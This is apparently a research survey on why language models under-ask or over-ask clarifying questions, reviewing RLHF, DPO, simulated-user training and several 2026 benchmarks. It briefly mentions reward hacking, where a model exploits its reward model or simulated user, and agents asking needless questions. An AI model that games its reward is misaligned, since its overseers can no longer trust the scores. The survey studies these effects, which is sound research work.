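The best evidence that policy gradients can teach a model what to ask comes from a task that requires the model to ask questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to ask exactly one question per missing detail, without knowing the number in advance. A simulated user answered from the full description. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that this description included.

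Training used a method close to GRPO, but without its division by the standard deviation. On new requests, the share of missing details in the final description rose from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent.

| | Without questions | With compulsory questions | Gained by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% | 12.9 points |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% | 64.6 points |

The model's ability to guess the details stayed about the same, so nearly all the improvement came from the conversation. On MediQ, by contrast, most of the improvement remained when the replies were blank.

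Several features of the task make it easier to learn. Every rollout contains questions, so comparing 32 rollouts for the same request shows which questions worked better. The reward increases with each recovered detail, whereas a MediQ agent gets no reward unless its diagnosis is right. Replies are also simple to use. If the user says the car is red, the model only has to write "red car", but in the preference task it has to turn a series of comparisons into numerical weights.

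The trained model also asked questions that were roughly 20 to 40 words longer and got longer replies, so it may have learned partly to fit more into each question. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the model stop at any point and adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the text, its advantage over the untrained model was 6 to 17 points, compared with 45 to 58 without these adjustments. The adjusted figures may understate the benefit of training, since a good question often needs a longer answer.

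Learning what to ask only partly taught the model when to stop. When allowed to decide this for itself, the untrained model rarely asked anything. The trained model asked more, but even with a user who would answer everything, it asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were missing details. Another version, trained with users who might lose patience, asked 4.8 fewer. Across versions and users, letting the model stop when it chose lowered the share of missing details it recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points. The training reward did not penalise questions, so stopping early had no benefit, but the model had never practised deciding when to stop during training.

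Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the model with 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph and could stop answering at any time. People answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, but conversations with the trained model improved the description's match to the original about twice as much. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to exploit its simulated user. Zou and colleagues tested their models only with simulated users, as did Murphy and Saenz.

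Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that language models playing bandits tended to settle too early on the best arm they had tried so far, and that reinforcement learning made them explore more. This is another counterexample to the idea that policy-gradient training generally suppresses exploration in language models. But in an ordinary bandit, the models didn't need to learn to use a turn on a question that brought no reward by itself.

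### When the model asks but still answers wrongly

Developers can also teach a model to ask by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example conversations. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, did this with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using conversations about companies' financial reports. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they chose to ask in 68 and 71 per cent of such cases, and rarely asked when they didn't need to.

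The final answers improved much less. Even when the models correctly chose to ask about an ambiguous question, Llama's final answer was right only 28 per cent of the time and Qwen's 18 per cent. Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining difficulty is interpreting the reply and answering correctly. These figures can't fully establish that, because they include cases where the model asked the wrong question. GPT-4o played the user and gave a useful reply only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset; otherwise it replied "irrelevant". Some wrong answers may also be calculation errors, since many questions require arithmetic on figures from a table.

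These results don't involve a policy gradient, but they show the behaviour that reinforcement learning might start from. A model that asks readily and then usually answers wrongly gets little reward for asking. Whether further training would preserve the habit of asking depends on how often the model could succeed by guessing. Su and Healey counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as a failure, so their scores don't measure how often a guess would be right.

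Murphy and Saenz tried supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on a third clinical task, reviewing requests to renew a prescription. After the supervised stage, MedGemma asked 2.8 questions per case. GRPO with the final reward reduced this to 1.3 and raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431. Some of the reduction was justified, because the supervised model asked too many questions about patients with no serious risk. But on the seven high-risk patients among the 60 tested, the average reward fell from 0.195 to 0.032, which was lower than before any training on the task.

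## Preference data that judges one reply at a time

In the training runs described above, the reward depended on the outcome of the whole episode, so a useful question could in principle earn credit. But developers also train assistants on rewards that cover only the next reply. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, the reward model, to predict annotators' choices between candidate replies, and use its scores as the assistant's reward.

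Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a study from Microsoft, write this objective beside the one an assistant ought to have. Let θ be the user's goal, q the request, a the assistant's replies, o the user's answers, and U the usefulness of the result. Training then maximizes the average of

- in RLHF: U(θ, q, a)
- over a whole conversation: U(θ, q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …)

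The user's answer doesn't appear in the RLHF version, so "Which flight, 7:10 or 10:40?" gets no credit for the booking that follows.

Optimizing this reward well makes the problem worse. Suppose annotators choose the question over an immediate booking 40 per cent of the time. A standard reward model then scores the question lower by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training reaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of asking by e^(−4.1), or about 0.017. An assistant that initially asked half the time would then ask less than 2 per cent of the time. This would happen even without a failure of exploration or credit assignment, and a perfect planner maximizing the same reward would also stop asking.

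The argument assumes that annotators don't think ahead. An annotator who imagined the user's answer and the booking that followed could give the question full credit, even when comparing single replies. Herlihy and colleagues doubt that annotators do this reliably. They add that annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and that their guesses may not match what real users want. An annotator who takes "the morning flight" to mean the first one won't see any need to ask.

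### Answering or hedging instead of asking

Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of conversations, and found that more than 23 per cent left out something critical. When they gave GPT-4 such requests, it mostly answered directly. It sometimes hedged with a long reply covering several possibilities, and less often asked a short question.

To measure the harm this does, they built a two-step task in which a simulated user wants a film that meets certain constraints but mentions only some of them. A recommendation's score is the share of constraints it meets, and a clarifying question scores nothing at the first step. By the second step, conversations that began with a question scored much higher than the others, especially when the request had mentioned at most one constraint. Hedging by listing several films scored lower than answering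 directly, because the score was an average over every film listed.

When GPT-4 was instructed to ask about important missing details, it asked more often and recommended better films. It could therefore ask useful questions, but usually didn't without the instruction. Herlihy and colleagues did not retrain the model, so the experiment can't show why, and they call the link to single-turn annotation a conjecture. The simulated user also answered every question patiently, which makes asking look better than it might be with real users.

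*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models identified 60 to 80 per cent of ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but almost always answered the same questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie attribute this to rewards that favour helpful-looking answers, though they did not test a reward model. The evidence that the models recognised ambiguity but didn't act on it is also weaker than those percentages suggest, because many of the models labelled clear questions as ambiguous too, and the prompt in the answering test told them to answer.

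### Questions before and after preference training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that preference training reduces questions. It examines "grounding acts", which speakers use to establish that they understand each other. These include clarifying questions ("Did you mean…?"), follow-up questions that ask for more information, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

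The study used 100 human conversations from each of three areas: emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages. The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain a grounding act. This figure averages the falls for three kinds of act, one of which, acknowledgement, seeks no information. In the teaching conversations, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did, in 11.6 per cent of messages compared with 12.0.

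To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) using UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences. DPO needs no reward model. For each pair of replies, it changes the model so as to increase

log σ(β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

Here y₊ is the preferred reply, y₋ the rejected one, π the model being trained, π₀ the starting model and σ the sigmoid function. Training on this objective makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

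The table gives the percentage of messages in the emotional-support conversations that contained each act.

| | Human supporters | Mistral after fine-tuning | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Follow-up questions became less common, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The measured rate of clarifying questions nearly doubled, but each figure is based on at most about 1,100 messages, so the increase is from roughly five questions to ten and could easily be chance. The combined rate of all three acts rose from 32.6 to 36.0 per cent.

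Shaikh and colleagues' claim that preference optimization "erodes" grounding is mainly about timing. They measured how well the model's grounding acts coincided with the human supporter's, beyond chance. This agreement fell during DPO for all three acts. But they started DPO from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement, so some decline was likely even if DPO did no harm. For clarifying questions, the agreement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero both before and after DPO.

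The Mistral experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training probably reduced follow-up questions, but doesn't show that it reduced clarifying questions. Before DPO began, fine-tuned Mistral already asked far fewer clarifying questions than people did, and about two thirds of its final shortfall in follow-up questions was present. Imitating example conversations may have contributed to these shortfalls, since the assistant asked a question in only 12 per cent of the examples.

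Shaikh and colleagues found further declines in Llama models that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Averaged over the three acts, the rate fell by 7.0 per cent after PPO and 12.1 per cent after DPO. These averages also combine questions with acknowledgements.

### What the preferences reward

In UltraFeedback, 13.8 per cent of preferred replies contain a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, a reply with a question would beat one without about 42 per cent of the time. That is close to the 40 per cent in the flight example, so even this mild preference against questions could greatly reduce asking under strong optimization. But Shaikh and colleagues counted every question, including a closing "Would you like more detail?", and did not check whether the request was ambiguous.

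In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a network to find recurring differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of being preferred over another of the same length. The table shows the differences most relevant to questions.

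| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving substantive advice | +3 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately without clarifying questions | −3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives caveats before answering | −4 |
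| Reddit | Gives concise advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31 |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4 |

The main text reports a consistent dislike of uncertainty and clarifying questions in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, but the table's two HH-RLHF rows point in opposite directions. So do the two Reddit rows and the two Chatbot Arena rows. Most of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena had no significant effect. The large Reddit figure may reflect a preference for concise advice more than a dislike of questions. The Tulu 3 row, the only one that specifies missing information, shows a slight preference for asking.

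Annotators who see one reply at a time therefore don't always mark questions down. Some of them may think ahead, or may distinguish a necessary question from an evasive one. The penalty seems to depend on who is judging and what they are judging. (Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as coding problems, so their results don't cover some of the tasks where a wrong guess is easiest to detect.)

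The 2026 evidence on reward models is indirect and mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases related to length and expressed uncertainty, which could count against a reply that asks instead of answering. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training when a model starts to exploit its reward model. In clinical counselling, the method added a penalty at step 37 for asking two or more distinct questions in one reply, so that reward model evidently did little to discourage questions. There appears to be no 2026 test of whether current reward models score a good clarifying question above a presumptuous answer to the same ambiguous request.

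### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues tested the single-turn explanation by changing how they labelled the preference data. Their "double-turn" labels credit a question with the answer that follows it. They used factual questions for which several annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. The procedure has five steps:

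1. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulate how each user would reply to each question.
3. Have a model answer the original request using each reply.
4. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and the direct answer by the share it satisfies immediately.
5. Label the higher-scoring option as preferred, and break ties in favour of the direct answer.

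Suppose five of ten users want the 7:10 and five want the 10:40. Booking the 7:10 scores 0.5. A question scores 1 if the assistant then books correctly for everyone, so it is preferred. If all ten users want the 7:10, both options score 1 and the tie-break favours booking at once. The options also tie in the split case if the assistant uses the replies so badly that it still satisfies only half the users. The labels therefore measure a question's value under the current policy. However, they almost ignore the user's trouble in answering, since a question that helps one user in ten is preferred even though it bothers the other nine.

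Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the single-turn comparison, they labelled the same candidate questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The F1 scores measure how well the models' answers match the wanted answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Preference labels | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
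| None (fine-tuning only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Double-turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels improved on single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The candidate questions and the algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the labels. But all the models in the table always ask a question, so the experiment shows that single-turn labels are poor at identifying which question to ask, but not that they discourage asking.

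Another set of models could choose between asking and answering. After double-turn training, the share of requests on which they asked a question rose from 12 to 56 per cent for Llama 2, from 40 to 57 per cent for Llama 3 and from 43 to 61 per cent for Gemma. All three also gave better answers. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version of these models on single-turn labels, so the study lacks the most direct test of the explanation.

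### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the same idea to longer conversations. To score a reply, they play out the next few turns with a user simulator. The reply's reward is the average, over these simulated continuations, of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

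In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user had not requested. The other asks about these choices. A judge that scored immediate helpfulness favoured the code. When the replies were scored immediately on whether they completed the task, both got zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the rest of the conversation was simulated, because the user's answers led to a correct program.

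Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards. The table compares two trained versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The document score measures similarity to a target article.

| | Documents | Code that passes tests | Correct maths answers | Interactivity (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
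| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5 per cent over the prompted model, but this is a relative gain on low starting scores. The best trained version gained 3 or 4 percentage points on code and maths. The increase in interactivity is less informative because the training reward included it.

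On document writing, Wu and colleagues also isolated the effect of looking ahead by training one version with the same combination of success, length and interactivity, but scoring each reply immediately. This version did worse than those trained on simulated continuations, and looking further ahead generally helped. Rewarding replies for seeming interactive was therefore not enough to produce the full improvement.

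The DPO version trained on coding also asked for clarification more often when answering questions about short texts. It did so in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it answered directly in only 72 per cent of clear cases, down from 90 per cent, so some of the extra questions were unnecessary.

In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. They took longer with the prompted model than with either of the other two, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". So users can benefit from an assistant that asks more, if it chooses its questions well. The study did not include a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of this benefit came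 from looking ahead.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

Ordinary DPO is useful for finding the cause because it learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of using a policy gradient on sampled rollouts, so the model doesn't have to discover questions by trying them. In the two-parameter example, the difference between log π(ask) and log π(guess) is the log-odds of asking, so the DPO gradient lacks the factor p that slows the policy gradient. At the start of training, a DPO pair therefore pushes the log-odds equally hard whether the model asks half the time or once in a thousand conversations.

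If a model asks fewer questions after DPO, the likely cause is the preference data, including features that happen to accompany questions, such as a short or incomplete answer. The fall in Mistral's follow-up questions is modest evidence for this. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are stronger evidence that the data can change how often a model asks, since models trained with DPO asked more once the labels reflected later answers.

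*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Google, using a version of DPO that samples new replies during training. If the model answers when it should have asked, its reply becomes the rejected one in the pair. If it asks, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues to a final answer. The whole exchange becomes the preferred example if that answer is right and the rejected one if it is wrong. Models trained this way handled ambiguous requests better than models trained with ordinary DPO or by imitation. However, they had extra help because the training data also indicated when to ask.

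CollabLLM's results with PPO suggest that a policy gradient can also learn to ask questions if the reward for each reply includes the reply's consequences. PPO did better than DPO on documents and code and worse on maths, though the two versions started from different models. Single-turn rewards can therefore make a model ask too few questions even when nothing is wrong with the policy gradient. But they can't explain why Murphy and Saenz's clinical model asked fewer questions after training on a reward that covered the whole case.

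### What a longer horizon leaves unsolved

When the rest of the conversation is scored, a question gets credit only to the extent that the model can use the reply. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having a separate model, already trained for the purpose, write the final answers. When they combined the two models into one, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. If a model misuses replies, as the models trained by Su and Healey often did, good questions would look worthless even under double-turn labels.

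Simulated outcomes are also noisy. Suppose a clarifying question raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, and a developer simulates one conversation after the question and one after a direct answer. The question scores higher 30 per cent of the time, scores lower 20 per cent of the time, and ties the other 50 per cent. If ties go to the direct answer, 70 per cent of the labels favour the worse reply. With ten simulations of each reply, the question scores higher about 59 per cent of the time, and with a hundred, about 91 per cent.

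For a similar reason, *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rejects scoring only the final response. Its tasks require long written answers, and the score of a whole answer is a poor measure of how useful any one question was, especially early in training, when useful questions are rare. The method instead rewards a question immediately if the user's reply reveals information missing from the request. Li and colleagues kept the reward for the final answer when training their clarifying agent, but added a separate reward for each question.

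## How often current models ask

Most of the training experiments described so far used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers can retrain those. Outsiders can't retrain the largest commercial models, so in 2026 several groups tested them by leaving details out of a task and recording whether the agent asked for the missing details.

### Building a clarification benchmark

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) started with 300 tasks that leading models could already solve. Half were programming tasks, and half required a database query. Annotators then removed, made vague or contradicted three to five details in each task. In one task, for example, the model must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop must be.

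Two checks test whether the missing details matter. Agents that can't ask questions must succeed on a task no more than 5 per cent of the time, so that guessing rarely works. When every detail is restored, at least one model must succeed close to 90 per cent of the time. A language model then acts as a knowledgeable colleague who has the list of missing details. If an agent's question targets a detail on the list, the model supplies it. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question".

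In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) automatically remove details from longer tasks, including office work and code repair. Each of their 285 variants lacks part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. They run agents on every variant to see the effect of the omission. In some variants the agents fail, in others they produce differing results, and in "benign" ones they succeed anyway. A benchmark needs some benign cases, because asking a question in them only takes up the user's time.

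Researchers can then measure three things:

- the asking rate, which is the share of runs with at least one question
- the accuracy of the decision to ask, which is whether the agent asks when something is missing, and about the right thing
- task success, which also depends on how well the agent uses the reply

Trinh and colleagues measure accuracy with a score called Ask-F1:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

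Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a missing detail, and recall is the share of missing details that its questions resolve. An agent that finds four of five missing details gets a combined score of 80 per cent if it asks five questions, four of them relevant. If it takes 50 questions to find the same four, its score is about 15 per cent.

Ask-F1 penalises needless questions, but it doesn't show whether asking was worthwhile. Suppose a task lacks four details. One agent asks a single question and resolves one of them. Another asks sixteen questions, four of which resolve all the missing details. Both have an Ask-F1 of 40 per cent, but only the second agent can finish the task, and its user had to deal with sixteen questions.

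### Asking rates on the web

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that operate a web browser. A language model played 44 users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. It rewrote 74 instructions in those users' words, often leaving requirements out, and answered up to five questions from the agent per run. About half the tasks were to find information on live websites. The rest were actions, such as ordering food or sending an email, on copies of real sites.

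| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Questions in total | Share about an omitted requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
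| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |

Users left out requirements mainly on the information tasks, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked anything in more than 5 per cent of those runs. These two models asked almost as often when given the original, complete instructions for the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 21.1 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 7.9 per cent, although each figure comes from only 38 runs.

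Of the 609 questions from all nine models, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement. A high asking rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked roughly 27 questions about omitted requirements and GPT-6 Astra roughly 24, although GPT-6 Astra asked more than twice as many questions overall.

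Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome. On action tasks, agents asked in 78 per cent of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16 per cent when the user simply told them to act.

Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the average share of requirements it met fell only slightly, from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent. On action tasks with complete instructions, the share fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent, because the simulated user replied with new constraints and the agent followed them. Across all the models, 78 per cent of the simulated user's answers contained details that weren't in the task. In four runs of one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated user answered 2025 or 2026 each time, but the website had data only for 2024,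 so all four runs failed. A real user might have given more useful answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether GPT-6 Astra should ask more.

Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. Of the runs that scored lower than the same model did on the original instruction, 17 per cent lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60 per cent, the agent used what the user had said but still got something wrong.

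### The same model in different software

A language model acts through a harness, the software that assembles the model's context and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses to separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. It used 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing.

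Averaged over the incomplete versions, the asking rate by model ranged from 6.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate varied more by harness, the software around the model. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. The same trained model can therefore ask far more or less often depending on its harness, but NullClaw accounts for almost all of that variation. Without it, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness.

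The asking rate also depended on what was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| What was wrong with the request | Runs with a question | Success, no replies | Estimated success with replies |
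|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time. The estimates in the last column assume that the reply supplies all the missing information and that the agent uses that information as well as if it had been in the original instructions. They are therefore closer to the value of information than to the value under the current policy.

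In the bottom row, where the request omitted a restriction, agents completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks but broke the restriction in every task they completed. An agent can easily see that a request lacks a goal, whereas an unstated restriction may leave no sign. Agents won't ask about a gap they fail to notice, however highly they value questions, so this row isn't clear evidence that they undervalue them.

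### Rapid improvement on HiL-Bench

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues reported that models did well when they had every detail and badly when they had to ask. The table gives the results for the database tasks. Success means at least one correct solution in three attempts.

| Model | Success with all details | Success when it must ask | Missing details resolved | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
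| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model succeeded more than 9.4 per cent of the time on the programming tasks when it had to ask. The best result across both kinds of task was 24 per cent. In late May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported a best result of around 30 per cent.

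By early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and Grok 4.7 at 76.0. These scores are apparently also percentages of tasks solved within three attempts. They aren't strictly comparable with the April results, because Claude Opus 4.6 had risen from 24 to 38 although it was the same model. But the gap between Opus 4.6 at 38 and Muse Wonder at about 80 on the same leaderboard is still large.

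A score of 80 doesn't mean that a model notices almost everything. Suppose a task lacks four details and the agent finds each one independently with probability r. It finds all four with probability r⁴, so its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is

1 − (1 − r⁴)³

For r = 0.61, this gives 36 per cent, close to the 39 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. Reaching 80 per cent takes r = 0.80, so an agent could achieve the top score while missing one detail in five on each attempt. (The assumption of independence is crude. GPT-5.4 did much better than the formula predicts, probably because it found all the details in a few easy tasks.)

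The test also encourages asking more than real use might. Its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 61 on this test but asked in only 2 per cent of information tasks in the web experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 and never asked in the web experiment's information tasks. The tasks are very different, but these models evidently can ask useful questions and apply the answers, at least when told to ask and given exact replies. GPT-4 showed a similar gap between what it could do and what it usually did in the film-recommendation experiment.

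### When an answer comes too late

In a long task, the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. The formula treats those actions as impossible to undo, like buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong flight.

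To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the LHAW variants and turned off the agents' ability to ask questions. They supplied the missing detail once the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions it usually needed with full instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

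| Missing detail | Never given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

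On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. Some of the MCP-Atlas results support Gulati and colleagues' summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the SWE-Bench Pro results do not. Even the latest answers helped there, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code after learning what the user wanted. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences mean little.

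The timing of a question could also affect how much credit it gets in training. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10 per cent of the task raises success by 0.38, but learning it halfway through raises it by only 0.04. A model that usually asks halfway through would therefore get about a tenth as much reward for asking as one that asks at 10 per cent. To learn the value of asking, the first model would have to ask earlier as well as more often.

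Gulati and colleagues also let three models from around the end of 2025 ask questions at any point in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, these questions came too late to help with a missing goal. But in the office tasks, the models succeeded so rarely, even with full instructions, that when they received the goal made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 per cent of sessions and Claude in 11 per cent, although GPT-5.2 asked more often.

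### Logs of real conversations

Benchmark designers choose how often requests lack information, so benchmark asking rates can't show how often models ask in ordinary use. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels.

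Their best-known result, that models were three times less likely than people to clarify, compares assistants, who clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, with the users they were talking to, who clarified in 6 per cent. People playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2 per cent of turns, so by this measure models clarified about as often as people in the same role. The tasks differed between the datasets, and "clarification" here includes clearing up a misunderstanding as well as asking about one.

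Other results suggest more strongly that the models asked too little. Users corrected models in 18 per cent of their turns and human assistants in 3 per cent. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. In WildChat, returning users began about 11 per cent of their sessions by correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous half hour. Shaikh and colleagues also found that one correction raised the probability of another from 12 to 30 per cent. A question at the start might have prevented some of these corrections, though it is impossible to tell from the logs how many.

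Coding agents appear to ask more often. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the agent pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews, and both rates rise with task complexity. On the most complex goals, the agent asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted in 7.1 per cent, according to the software company Cosmic.

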